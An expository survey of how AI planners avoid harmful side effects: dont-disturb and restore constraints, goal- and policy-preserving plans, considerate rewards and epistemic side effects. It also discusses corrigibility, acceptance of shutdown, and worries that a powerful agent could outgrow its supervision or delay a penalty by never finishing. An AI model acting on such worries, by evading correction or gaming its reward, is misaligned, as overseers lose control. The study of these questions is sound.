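*A Vocabulary for Indexing Plan Interactions and Repairs* (Hammond and Seifert, 1992) describes three general repairs for such cases. John can look for a plan that doesn't require going outside, do something about the rain, or deal with getting wet, either by using an umbrella or by drying off afterwards. The disk problem is similar if the user has a standing goal of keeping a copy of the paper. Deleting the paper violates that goal only because there is no backup. Plan B avoids deleting the paper, and plan C changes the circumstance by making a backup. Drying off would correspond to recovering the paper after plan A, which the agent can't do.

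Hammond and Seifert divided each repair into three variants and compared the resulting nine with people's answers to six everyday problems, such as collecting an exam while avoiding the professor. They found that 93% of the answers matched one of the nine. The categories are broad, since one is to put up with the violation. Each problem also stated the threatened goal, so the experiment shows how people repair a conflict they have been told about but provides little evidence of how they decide what is worth preserving.

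In PANDORA that decision comes from the planner's likes and dislikes. Wilensky accepts the plan with the dog because John "presumably doesn't care if Fido gets wet". The plan removes the conflict, but Fido still gets wet. Hammond and Seifert recommend using another agent only if the plan isn't a problem for that agent. A planner can apply this condition only if it knows what would be a problem for others.

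Carbonell's list of the sources of people's goals includes threats to themselves and their children, and social goals such as protecting property, defending other members of the group and obeying its laws. A disk agent has none of these unless a designer supplies them. If it has a standing goal to keep the only copies of users' work, simulating plan A will reveal a conflict. Without such a goal, PANDORA would have no more basis than NONLIN for sparing the paper.

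Preservation goals are also weaker than causal links in one respect. A causal-link planner never accepts a plan that breaks one of its links. If Wilensky's planner can't resolve a conflict, it compares the values of the goals and may abandon the less valuable one or satisfy it only in part. For example, John could partly satisfy his goal of staying dry by running to the newspaper so that he gets a little less wet.

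### The argument that subgoals restrain an agent

PANDORA gets its extra protection from extra goals. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, that subgoals by their nature provide some protection. They imagine a person whose only final goal (they call it "terminal") is to bake one chocolate cake. The person doesn't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But there is no cocoa powder in the house, so getting some becomes a subgoal. If the oven melts during the trip to the supermarket, or the eggs break in the rush, the cake becomes harder to make. The subgoal therefore comes with implicit constraints against making the other subgoals much harder.

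Causal links already provide the protection described so far. The baking step needs the oven and the eggs, so a planner would protect them only until that step.

In the second example, a chef cares only about a restaurant's long-term success, and a customer orders a chocolate cake. The chef doesn't know what future customers will order, so it makes sense not to waste ingredients or damage tools that any of the likely dishes might need. Other chefs share the same final goal, so the chef also has reason to be predictable, for example by putting leftover eggs where the others will look for them. These constraints protect facts for consumers that may never appear, which a causal link can't do because it needs a known consumer.

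Wentworth and Lorell think this resembles corrigibility, which means accepting correction, including shutdown, from the people in charge. They connect it to instrumental convergence, the observation that many final goals share the same subgoals. In the restaurant, nearly every task requires clean plates, counter space and money. AI safety researchers usually worry that an agent will seize such resources. A chef who shares the other chefs' final goal would instead keep the resources available to them.

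The most speculative step is to remove the final goal altogether. The agent would then have only the kind of goals that usually serve as subgoals, and it would avoid obstructing any subgoal that many final goals share. Wentworth and Lorell hope that such an agent would stay out of people's way whatever they wanted, and would make its behaviour easy to understand. They present this as a research direction, and someone would still have to write out the implicit constraints for a class of problems and check that similar ones appear in other classes.

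### Objections within a shared goal

One commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post agrees that a well-built subprocess should let the process above it stop or modify it, but doubts whether anyone can build an AI that stays like this when it is far more powerful than whatever supervises it. Another commenter points out that pursuing a shared goal can require obstructing others who share it. For example, a head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation makes every other chef's current subgoal temporarily impossible, although the restaurant may do better afterwards.

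An agent could follow the constraints by checking each action against the final goal. This takes a lot of computation when many subgoals are in progress, because their actions can combine in so many ways, and it is impossible for an agent without a final goal. The alternative is to restrict all the agent's actions to local, reversible changes. The commenter who drew this distinction expects such restrictions to be either easy to get around or so strict that they paralyse the agent. An agent could also stop and ask a human when an action seemed unusually hard to reverse, but Wentworth and Lorell's agent doesn't necessarily have a human to consult.

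Another proposal in the thread replaces fixed constraints with prices. The agent would charge each subgoal for the materials it used and the noise or pollution it caused, and could pursue a subgoal if it was worth the charge. One author agreed that this expresses the same idea and didn't particularly expect hard constraints to appear in practice. Prices would make the restraint negotiable, like Wilensky's preservation goals. They would also protect only what the agent had priced, so if the paper had no price, the agent could delete it without charge.

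### Facts that serve none of the agent's goals

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the chef might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city, who contributes nothing to the restaurant. They hope instrumental convergence will cover this case, because the taxi driver also needs money, space and working equipment. One commenter predicted that an agent pursuing only convergent subgoals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. One of the two authors replied that the constraints would forbid this wherever it interfered with other subgoals under many different final goals.

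That reply helps the taxi driver only if the agent counts the driver's subgoals among those it must not obstruct. Another commenter wrote that a chef's constraints don't do much to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. The chef doesn't count the cockroaches' subgoals. A related comment concludes that designers must still specify something about what matters, though perhaps less precisely than they would without this approach.

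Another objection is that the reasoning fails once one agent has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power that nobody else can stop it. This doesn't affect the chef, who spares the oven because the restaurant needs to succeed, not out of fear of the other chefs. It is more serious for strangers, whose resources an agent might leave alone because it needs their cooperation. A sufficiently powerful agent wouldn't need it. Commenters also mention warfare and law enforcement, where obstructing somebody else's subgoals may be the whole purpose of the task.

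### When the agent does not know what comes next

Uncertainty about later tasks does extend an agent's restraint, and the disk example shows by how much. Suppose the agent expects one more request after freeing the space. With probability 0.2 the request will need the paper, with probability 0.1 it will need the video, and otherwise it will need neither. The probability that a plan makes the next request impossible is

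$$L(\text{plan}) = \sum_g p(g)\,[\,g \text{ is unreachable from the plan's final state}\,],$$

where $p(g)$ is the probability of request $g$, and the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Plan A scores 0.2, because the paper is gone. Plans B and C score 0, because the agent can recover whichever file it deleted. An agent that cares about the next request now has a reason to avoid plan A, even though its current goal doesn't mention the paper.

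But uncertainty about future tasks protects a fact only if the agent thinks some task might need it. Suppose the paper is a private diary that its owner would never ask the agent to use. The probability of a request that needs it is then 0, so plan A scores as well as plan B, even though the owner may still want the diary to exist.

The same limit applies if the agent is uncertain about its final goal. One commenter recalls older results from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, suggesting that such uncertainty doesn't make an agent corrigible. An agent that maximises expected utility can average its candidate goals, weighted by probability, and pursue the average as if it were a single known goal. An author replies that their proposal uses uncertainty differently. The agent is supposed to act as though the agents around it share its final goal, and not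 relying on any particular final goal is meant to make this behaviour general.

However, an agent that protected only what most final goals need would protect free disk space but might well sacrifice the paper, which is useful for very few goals. To protect the paper, the agent would have to give weight to those few goals, so it would need some information about what the user values.

Max Harms favours a different route to corrigibility. In an interview with Wilbin, he argues that the only safe design is an AI that defers entirely to its human operators and has no views of its own about how the world should be. The disk agent could then ask its operators before deleting the diary, but it would still have to recognise that the deletion was worth asking about.

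## Protecting facts that no goal mentions

A causal link protects a fact only while a later step needs it, so a planner needs another kind of rule to spare the paper in plan A. Weld and Etzioni proposed two such rules. They named their article after the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Asimov's second law requires robots to obey orders unless this would conflict with the first. Weld and Etzioni keep this priority but replace "harm" with conditions that a planner can check.

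Weld and Etzioni consider richer descriptions of harm. With a utility function, which ranks states of the world, the agent has to search for the best plan, and in the worst case it must examine every plan. The agent could instead prove in a temporal logic that each action is harmless, but this also takes too much computation. Engineers could tune a simple reactive agent until it behaved safely, but they would have to start again for every new goal and for every user with a different idea of harm. Weld and Etzioni therefore settle for any plan that achieves the goal and satisfies a list of constraints. They don't claim that this is the right way to formalise Asimov's law.

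### What dont-disturb forbids

The first kind of rule is the dont-disturb constraint. For the disk, a suitable one is

$$\text{dont-disturb}(f \text{ on disk} \lor f \text{ backed up}),$$

where $f$ stands for any file and $\lor$ means "or". This is close to Weld and Etzioni's own example, which protects files that have no copy on tape. The variable means that one rule covers every file, including a private diary that nobody would ever ask the agent to use. It doesn't cover anything that isn't a file.

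Let $W_0$ describe the world at the start and $W_j$ the world after the plan's $j$th action. A sequence of $n$ actions satisfies dont-disturb($C$) if, for every $j$ from 1 to $n$ and every way $\theta$ of filling in the variables of $C$,

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta.$$

The symbol $\models$ means that the description on the left logically implies the condition on the right. In the disk example, any file that has a copy somewhere at the start must still have one after every action. If a plan leaves the order of its steps open, the condition must hold for every order the plan permits.

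The definition forbids only new violations. Suppose the constraint is that a certain user's files must be unreadable to others, but one is already readable when the agent starts. The agent doesn't have to fix that file, but it mustn't make any of the user's other files readable. It may also delete temporary files that it created, since they didn't exist at the start.

Measuring against the starting state also keeps any set of dont-disturb constraints consistent, because an agent that does nothing breaks none of them. If rules instead required their conditions to be true throughout, two of them could contradict each other, and no general procedure can decide whether a set of such rules is consistent. Dont-disturb constraints can still conflict with the goal, since doing nothing rarely achieves it.

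Weld and Etzioni illustrate the consistency claim with dont-disturb($P(x) \land \neg P(x)$), where $\land$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". They read this constraint as forbidding changes to the truth value of $P$ for any object. Under their formal definition, however, it forbids nothing, because no consistent description implies a contradiction and so the "if" part is never satisfied. Preventing those changes requires two constraints, one on $P(x)$ and one on $\neg P(x)$.

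### The violation function and the four responses

A planner could simulate each finished plan and reject the unsafe ones, but it would then learn of the damage only after doing all the work. Weld and Etzioni test each new action before adding it to the plan. Their violation function takes one effect of the action and one constraint, and returns the circumstances in which the effect would break the constraint. For example,

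$$\text{violation}(\neg P,\; P \lor Q) = \neg Q.$$

Making $P$ false breaks "$P$ or $Q$" only if $Q$ is false too. The function returns "true" if the effect always breaks the constraint and "false" if it never does. For deleting the paper, it returns "*paper backed up* is false", and for deleting the video, it returns "*video backed up* is false". It returns "false" for every effect of the backup and the two recoveries.

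This resembles the search for threats to causal links, but here the fact doesn't have to be a precondition of any later step. If the function returns anything except "false", the planner must choose one of four responses.

| Response | When it is available | What the planner does | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Adds the action | Linear in the size of the initial state |
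| Confront | The effect happens only under a condition $S$ | Adds the action and a subgoal to make $S$ false before it | Linear in the size of $S$ |
| Evade | The breach depends on a condition $R$, which the violation function has returned | Adds the action and a subgoal that ensures $R$ is false after it | The time to regress that subgoal through the action |
| Refuse | Always | Leaves the action out and looks for another way to achieve the subgoal | Constant |

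Planners also use confrontation to repair ordinary threats with conditional effects. Evasion is similar, but it uses an alternative within the constraint instead of a condition on the action's effect. Because evasion concerns the state after the action, the planner has to work out by goal regression what must be true beforehand.

Disavowal, as Weld and Etzioni state it, can allow a plan that the formal definition forbids. Suppose the agent has already carried out plan C, so that the only copy of the paper is the backup. The user now wants the backup tape cleared too, with the disk space still free, and the agent has an extra action that erases a backup. Erasing the paper's backup would break the constraint unless the paper is on the disk, so the planner evades by recovering the paper first. The recovery uses up the free space, so the planner deletes the paper again to free it. Since the paper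 was off the disk at the start of this request, the planner can disavow the deletion, and both copies are gone. The formal definition forbids this plan because the paper had a copy at the start. To rule it out, the planner would need to check that the whole constraint was already false for the paper, not just that the paper was already off the disk.

### The disk plans under the constraint

Plan A would delete the paper while it has no backup. Disavowal fails because the paper is on the disk at the start, and confrontation fails because the deletion removes the paper unconditionally. The planner can therefore only evade or refuse.

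To evade, the planner needs *paper backed up* to be true after the deletion. Deleting the paper doesn't affect its backup, so regression gives the same fact as a condition before the deletion. The planner adds this condition to the deletion's preconditions and can satisfy it only by backing up the paper first, which produces plan C.

The deletion now depends on the backup, whereas no step did when the goal was only *space free*. Plan C therefore gains a fourth causal link, from the backup to the deletion. This link puts the two steps in the right order from the start, so the planner no longer has a threat to remove.

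Plan B also passes by evasion, but it needs no extra step. Deleting the video requires *video backed up*, which is already true at the start, so the planner only records one more link.

| Plan | Condition the deletion needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A: delete paper | *paper backed up*, which is false | Blocked |
| B: delete video | *video backed up*, true at the start | Allowed |
| C: back up paper, delete paper | *paper backed up*, true after the first step | Allowed |

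A planner that looks for the shortest plan will now return B. If neither file had a backup and the agent couldn't make one, the planner would rule out both deletions and find no plan. Weld and Etzioni intend this outcome, because they rank dont-disturb constraints above the user's orders. An agent that can free space only by deleting valuable files should refuse the request.

The check is fast. If an action has $e$ effects and a constraint contains $c$ basic conditions in a standard form, one check takes time proportional to $e \times c$. Deleting the paper has two effects and the constraint has two conditions, so the check makes four comparisons. If the planner hasn't yet chosen which file to delete, the check may report a conflict that a later choice would avoid, so the planner stays safe but may miss a valid plan. Weld and Etzioni believe that removing this defect would make the check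 take exponential time in the worst case.

The constraints' effect on the search is harder to predict. Refusing an action leaves the planner with fewer options at that point, which can speed it up. But if the refused action was the easy way to the goal, the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe plan, and may never stop. Weld and Etzioni's claim to "detect potential harm in polynomial time" refers to the checks, not to finding a safe plan.

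### Cleaning up afterwards

A dont-disturb constraint can be too strict because it applies after every action. To search old mail, for example, an agent may have to uncompress some files. If a dont-disturb constraint required compressed files to stay compressed, it couldn't start, although it could easily compress them again at the end. Weld and Etzioni's second rule, restore, applies only to the final state. A plan satisfies restore($C$) with respect to a goal $G$ if, for every $\theta$,

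$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_n \models C\theta \text{ or } G \models \neg C\theta.$$

The last part excuses the agent if the goal itself requires the condition to be false. An agent asked to uncompress a file doesn't have to compress it again. As with dont-disturb, the agent is responsible only for changes from the starting state and needn't tidy up after others.

The planner enforces restore constraints in two phases. First it finds a safe plan for the goal without considering tidiness. Then it runs the violation function on each effect of the plan's actions and each restore constraint. If an effect might break a constraint that was true at the start, the planner adds the lost fact as a clean-up goal. For an effect that applies to a whole class of objects, such as uncompressing everything in a folder, it adds one goal for each object whose condition was true at the start.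 It then extends the plan to achieve these goals. If it runs out of ways to achieve one, it drops that goal and moves on to the next.

The planner also has to check its clean-up actions, because cleaning can make a new mess. Wiping a kitchen counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor, and the planner can either sweep the floor afterward or catch the crumbs as they fall.

This method doesn't always find a tidy plan, even if one exists. Suppose the user wants no new backups left on the tape, which amounts to restore($\neg$ *f backed up*). Plan B satisfies this constraint, but plan C doesn't. If the first phase chooses plan C, the second can't repair it, because none of the agent's five actions removes a backup. The planner could go back to the first phase whenever the second fails, but it might then have to search every way of achieving the goal.

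Weld and Etzioni write that the problem didn't arise in the cases they investigated, for two reasons. First, most actions in kitchens and on computers are reversible, partly because people have made them so, for example by installing dishwashers or providing an "uncompress" command for every "compress". Second, they conjecture that the planner can usually achieve clean-up goals in any order without one undoing another. If both conditions hold, the extra work grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan.

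The argument is plausible for compressed files, but the paper has no experiment measuring how often it holds. It also implies that restore takes the least work where damage matters least, because the agent can undo it. The designer needs dont-disturb to prevent irreversible damage.

### When the goal rules out a complete clean-up

Suppose the user also wants every file back on the disk at the end, so the designer adds restore(*f on disk*). The first phase still returns plan B. In the second phase, the planner finds that the video is missing and adds *video on disk* as a clean-up goal. Only "recover video" can achieve it, but the paper is on the disk, so the recovery would delete *space free*, which the goal requires.

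If the planner may add only one clean-up step, it abandons the clean-up and returns plan B unchanged. This matches the ranking Weld and Etzioni want, in which tidiness comes after both safety and the user's request.

With more steps available, the planner could confront the conflict by backing up and deleting the paper before it recovers the video. This restores the video but leaves the paper missing, so the paper needs its own clean-up goal. No sequence of the five actions leaves both files on the disk with space free, so the planner has to give up one of the two clean-up goals. If it gives up the paper's, it ends in the same state as plan C, but after four steps instead of two. It might instead keep adding deletions and recoveries forever. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that an unachievable clean-up goal may keep a planner from halting, so in practice the second phase needs a limit.

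Plan B is the result they want, but it doesn't satisfy their definition of restore. The definition would excuse the missing video only if the goal implied that the video must be off the disk. *Space free* doesn't imply this, because the agent could have removed the paper instead. The missing paper in plan C isn't excused for the same reason. The goal requires one of the two files to be missing, but not a particular one, so every successful plan violates restore(*f on disk*), and no tidy plan exists under the formal definition.

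Their own explanation suggests a broader excuse. They ask what the agent should do if "the only way to satisfy a user command" leaves a file uncompressed, and answer that the command should take priority. Whether there is only one way depends on which plans are available, but the formula depends only on what the goal implies. A definition closer to their explanation would excuse a set of breaches if no plan could achieve the goal with only some of them, or none. Plans B and C, which each take one file off the disk, would then be acceptable, but a plan that left both files off would not.

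### Resources, inaction and incomplete knowledge

Neither rule works for resources that the agent must use up to achieve its goal. An agent can't restore the eggs it breaks for an omelette, and a ban on breaking eggs would rule out the omelette. Weld and Etzioni suggest marking valuable resources with a "min-consume" constraint, so that the agent uses as little of them as possible. But to know that a plan uses the least, the agent may have to compare every plan that achieves the goal, and they rejected utility functions to avoid that computation. In the disk example, plan C uses some backup tape and plan B uses none, but a planner that stopped at the first safe plan might return C without ever considering B.

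Asimov's law also covers harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni call an agent vigilant if it prevents people from harming themselves, and they regard the familiar confirmation prompt before a user deletes all their files as a primitive form of vigilance. A designer could add a name to each constraint to show whose actions it covers. With "self", the agent watches only its own actions. With "Sam", it also tries to stop Sam from breaking the condition, and with "everyone", it applies the constraint to all agents.

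Weld and Etzioni see several problems with this proposal. The agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so it might undo their work. For example, if a user deliberately deleted an old draft, an agent with a restore constraint covering everyone's changes could put it back. The agent would also have trouble telling when a person had finished and it could start tidying. Weld and Etzioni expect users to find vigilance extremely annoying. If the agent can't fully observe the world, it might even neglect its tasks and spend all its time checking for danger.

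They consider complete information and an otherwise unchanging world the most important assumptions to weaken. Their definition of dont-disturb shows why this is difficult, because it protects a condition only if the agent's initial description implies it. With complete information, this covers every true condition. But if the agent hasn't listed a folder's contents, its description doesn't imply that any particular file in the folder exists. The definition would then have to change, or the agent could empty the folder without breaking a constraint.

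### Hands-off goals and later planners

Software agents at the University of Washington, where Weld and Etzioni worked, did have to act with incomplete information. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes Rodney, a software robot that carried out requests by issuing UNIX commands. Rodney's planning language allowed a fact to be true, false or unknown. The language also had "hands-off" goals, which forbade a plan to change a given fact. One example in the paper prevents Rodney from deleting any file.

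A rule like that would block plans A, B and C. By contrast, dont-disturb can protect a combination of facts, so the agent may delete a file as long as a backup remains. This makes the rule more useful, but it also requires the designer to decide which substitutes are good enough.

Rodney's language was also designed to prevent a side effect of looking for information. If a user asks the agent to find a file called "core-dump", a planner that treats this as an ordinary goal could rename "paper.tex" to "core-dump". If the user then has the file deleted, the paper is lost. Etzioni and colleagues therefore used a separate kind of goal, "find-out", which requires the agent to learn whether something is true without changing it.

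The group's next agent, the Internet Softbot, could send documents and search for people online. Etzioni and Weld (1994) wanted it to be safe, tidy, thrifty and vigilant, but they wrote in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* that their safety ideas were preliminary and "as yet unimplemented".

Some of these ideas entered the softbot's planning language. *Leap Before You Look* (Golden, 1998) presented PUCCINI, a planner that controlled the Internet Softbot. PUCCINI kept hands-off goals and could also express tidiness, for which Golden cites Weld and Etzioni. A goal marked "initially" requires the agent to find out whether a fact was true when the agent received the request. Changing the fact can't achieve this, because the change hides the original value. After learning the value, the agent may change the fact as long as it restores the original value by the end. For example, to leave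 a folder with some compressed files as it was, the agent first has to check which files were compressed.

This handles some cases where the agent lacks information that Weld and Etzioni's definition assumes it has. However, a tidiness goal in this form is part of the main goal, so the planner doesn't automatically rank it lower. If the disk agent had such a goal for both files, it would have to report that the task was impossible.

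Later research on side effects mostly used Markov decision processes, but *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) proposes the problem as a challenge for symbolic planning. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz et al., 2022) studies a closely related constraint, a condition that must be false throughout a plan. If the starting state is known, a designer can translate dont-disturb into this form by listing the files that have a copy at the start and forbidding every state in which any of them has no copy.

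An avoid condition doesn't need causal links, so it also suits planners that search through complete states. The simplest method discards each state in which the condition is true. Steinmetz and colleagues developed techniques to recognise when the planner can no longer avoid the condition, even before it becomes true. In a large experiment, these techniques often did better than both the simplest method and translating the condition into an ordinary planning problem.

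*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) instead attaches danger conditions to individual actions. A counter records the dangers that a plan triggers, and if the limit is zero, a single danger makes the plan unsafe. For the disk, the designer would mark "delete paper" as dangerous if *paper backed up* is false, which is the same condition that the violation function returns. But the designer would have to work out this danger condition by hand, and repeat the work for any other action that can destroy the paper, such as saving another file over it. With dont-disturb, the designer states the condition once, and the planner derives the dangerous cases from each action's list of effects.

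## Choosing what to protect when there is no list

A designer can use dont-disturb only after thinking of a condition to protect. If nobody writes a rule about files without copies, the planner will accept plan A. Klassen and colleagues looked for measures of damage that don't need a separate rule for each thing worth keeping. They count changed facts, goals that other agents can no longer reach, and routines of other agents that no longer work.

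### Counting changed facts

The simplest measure counts the facts a plan changes beyond those the goal requires. Klassen and colleagues call these changes fluent side effects, and they call a plan fluent-preserving if no other plan for the same goal has fewer.

In the disk example, plan A changes only *paper on disk* and plan B changes only *video on disk*. Plan C changes *paper on disk* and *paper backed up*. The scores are 1, 1 and 2, so plan C looks worst even though it is the careful plan.

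Klassen and colleagues mention that a designer could give some fluents more weight than others, but that wouldn't help here. Plan C makes the same change as plan A plus one more, so it can never score better than A unless the new backup has a negative weight. The user cares whether the paper is on the disk *or* in the backup, and a sum over separate fluents can't express this.

### Goals that others can no longer reach

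The second measure includes other agents, each with its own actions. The acting agent first carries out its plan, and then some agent, possibly the same one, tries to achieve its own goal. Klassen and colleagues compare this to roommates who cook separately in a shared kitchen and should each leave it usable for whoever comes next.

A plan has a goal side effect on agent $i$ if $i$ could have reached some goal $g$ from the starting state but can't reach it from the state the plan leaves behind. Given a list $H$ of pairs of a goal and an agent, and a weight $w$ for each pair, the score of a plan $\pi$ is

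$$\sum_{(g,i)\in H} w(g,i)\,[\,g \text{ is unachievable by agent } i \text{ after } \pi\,],$$

where the bracket is again 1 if true and 0 if false. A goal-preserving plan has the lowest possible score.

Suppose the user can recover files and may want to open the paper, which must be on the disk to be opened. With a weight of 1, plan A scores 1, and plans B and C score 0. The designer no longer has to decide that a backup is an acceptable substitute, as the dont-disturb rule required, because the planner derives this from the user's ability to recover the file.

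Plan C also scores 1 if the agent is the only one that can recover files. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter agents can't. Measures such as relative reachability and attainable utility would miss this because they depend only on the acting agent's abilities.

Klassen and colleagues suggest two ways to set the weights. A weight can be the probability that an agent will pursue the goal next, as in the earlier calculation of $L(\text{plan})$ for an unknown next request. It can also reflect the importance of keeping an option open, even one that nobody is likely to use. The second kind of weight can protect the private diary that its owner would never ask the agent to open, if someone puts it on the list.

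### Routines that no longer work

The third measure accounts for cases where a user can still reach a goal but has to work out a new way of doing it. A plan has a policy side effect if an agent's existing policy would have reached a goal from the starting state but doesn't reach it after the plan. The score is again a weighted sum, but over pairs of a goal and a policy.

A user whose fixed routine is to open the paper at once will get an error after plan C, because the routine doesn't include recovering the file.

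| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed fluents | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Goal of opening the paper, user can recover files | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal of opening the paper, only the agent can recover files | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Routine of opening the paper at once | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A plan that makes a goal unreachable also defeats every policy that would have reached it. But a plan can defeat a policy and still leave the goal reachable, as plan C shows.

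The last two measures extend the consumer in a causal link beyond the agent's own plan. A policy side effect treats the steps of other people's routines as consumers. The user's routine depends on a link from the start to the opening of the paper, and the agent's deletion comes between them, so it breaks the link in the usual way. A goal side effect is more lenient because it lets the user find another producer for the same fact, such as recovering the backup. Fluent side effects don't involve a consumer, so the new backup counts against plan C even though it interferes with nobody.

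### Turning side effects into costs

Many existing planners can find the plan with the lowest total cost when each action has a cost. Klassen and colleagues translate all three measures into problems of this kind and prove that the lowest-cost plans for each translated problem correspond to the plans with the lowest side-effect score.

For fluent side effects, the translation adds an "end" action that becomes available once the goal holds. This action disables the original actions, and the planner must then add one bookkeeping action for every fluent outside the goal. Each bookkeeping action has cost 0 if the fluent has its original value and cost 1 if it has changed. In the disk example, two of the four such fluents have changed after plan C, so the total cost of the bookkeeping actions is 2.

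The translation for policy side effects uses goal regression, which planners of the 1970s used to find a place for a new step. It works backwards from each listed goal through the other agent's routine to find the conditions under which the rest of the routine would still succeed. If the state after the plan meets any of these conditions, the bookkeeping action adds no penalty. Otherwise it adds a penalty equal to the weight of that pair. Opening the paper requires *paper on disk*, which is false after plan C, so the penalty applies.

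Goal side effects need the most elaborate translation, because there is no fixed routine to check and the planner must in effect solve the other agents' planning problems as well as its own. Once the agent's goal holds, a special action saves a copy of the whole state. For each listed pair of agent and goal, the planner then tries to reach the goal using that agent's actions. A bookkeeping action adds no penalty if the attempt succeeds and adds the pair's weight if it fails. The planner then restores the saved state before trying the next pair.

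### What the experiments found

Klassen and colleagues tested the translations on their own domain and on adapted versions of three standard ones (zenotravel, floortile and storage). In their own domain, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells. If it drives straight to the factory, all three goals become unreachable. If it follows a more careful plan, it cleans some cells on the way and makes only one goal unreachable, although the raccoon has to take a different route to the fountain.

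The results cover twelve problems, two of which repeat an earlier problem with extra irrelevant objects. The totals below are for the other ten.

| Type of plan | Changed fluents | Blocked routines (of 52) | Unreachable goals (of 27) | Planning time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77 | 40 | 6 | 0.4 to 0.5 s |
| Fluent-preserving | 50 | 33 | 4 | 6.2 to 20.2 s |
| Policy-preserving | not reported | 11 | not reported | 4.9 to 10.4 s |
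| Goal-preserving | not reported | not reported | 1 | 14.1 to 97.2 s |

Fluent-preserving plans changed about a third fewer facts than standard plans but did little to help other agents. In six of the ten problems, both kinds of plan blocked the same number of routines. In the wildlife problem, the fluent-preserving plan changed 13 facts instead of 17, but the animals still lost all three goals. In one floortile problem, it made a goal unreachable that the standard plan left reachable.

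Policy-preserving plans blocked far fewer routines. There is less evidence for goal-preserving plans, because standard plans made at least one goal unreachable in only three of the ten problems. Klassen and colleagues warn that the number of side effects depends heavily on the details of each domain.

Planning took considerably longer, and translating a problem took up to 18 seconds more. When the researchers tripled the number of objects in one storage problem by adding irrelevant ones, fluent-preserving planning time rose from 7.0 to 163.5 seconds and translation time from 0.9 to 49.8 seconds. They attribute the slower translation to a program that naively writes out every action for every object. A real disk with thousands of files would need a better method.

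All three measures also look only one goal ahead, and they assume that the other agents wait until the acting agent has finished.

### Rewards that include other agents

The same research group applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where a goal can be more or less costly to reach instead of simply reachable or not. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, add a term to the agent's reward when it reaches a final state $s'$:

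$$\alpha_1\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s').$$

Here $r$ is the agent's ordinary reward. Each $V$ is a value function that gives the return another agent can expect from $s'$, and $P(V)$ is the probability the acting agent assigns to it. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the agent's own reward and other agents' expected returns count, respectively.

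The main experiment used four tasks in a simulated kitchen to compare this reward with the task reward alone and with a reward based on the acting agent's own ability to do future tasks. Each cell below gives the extra steps for the acting agent and then for the next agent.

| What the reward covers | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current task only | 0, blocked | 0, blocked | 0, blocked | 0, 0 |
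| Acting agent's own future tasks | 1, 0 | 1, blocked | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Other agents' future tasks | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the peanut task, the next cook has an allergy, but an agent that considers only its own future cooking wipes the kitchen without disinfecting it. In the salt task, a tall agent puts the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter agent needs an extra step to get it. In the cookie task, the considerate agent preheats an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next agent two steps.

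Preheating the oven is a helpful side effect, but a designer may not want the agent to look for ways to help. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also tried replacing $V(s')$ with the smaller of $V(s')$ and the value of the starting state, so that the agent loses reward for making others worse off but gains none for making them better off. In one example, six agents all want to play with a doll. The acting agent leaves the doll near the majority under the original reward, but under the modified reward it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one agent worse off.

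The size of $\alpha_2$ also matters. In an earlier version of *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) had two agents work at the same time in a workshop with one key. Returning the key lowered the first agent's reward by 1 and raised the second agent's by 90, so the first agent returned it once $\alpha_2$ exceeded 1/90. When $\alpha_2$ exceeded 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which left the total reward unchanged. In the 2022 experiments, an agent with a very high coefficient gave up so much of its own reward to carry extra materials for its successor that the two agents' average reward fell.

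If the penalty comes at the end of the task, an agent may have an incentive to postpone it by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and the agent can always reach a terminal state. A harder problem is that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and there is no obvious way to choose coefficients that make them comparable.

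The group extended the work on considerate agents to agentic AI in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024). *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines that work with theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to others.

### Side effects on what people know

Plan C leaves the paper recoverable, but the user still believes it is on the disk. The score for goal side effects does not reflect this, because it requires only that some plan exists for the user, whether or not the user knows about the backup.

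*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change in someone's knowledge or beliefs that was not specified in the agent's objective. The agent may create a false belief, for example by secretly moving something, or leave people ignorant of where things are. Even a true belief can do harm, as when an assistant reveals a surprise party.

To avoid some of these effects, they changed the considerate reward so that the human's expected return depends on both the final state and what the human has observed. They tested it in a kitchen where the human can't see the robot's actions or look inside closed cupboards. A robot that considered only its own task left all the utensils and dishes in the nearest cupboard. A human looking for the dishes lost 7 points of reward searching for them, and a human who would check only one cupboard never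 finished. With the new reward, the robot put everything back where the human expected it, which lowered its own reward by 4 points.

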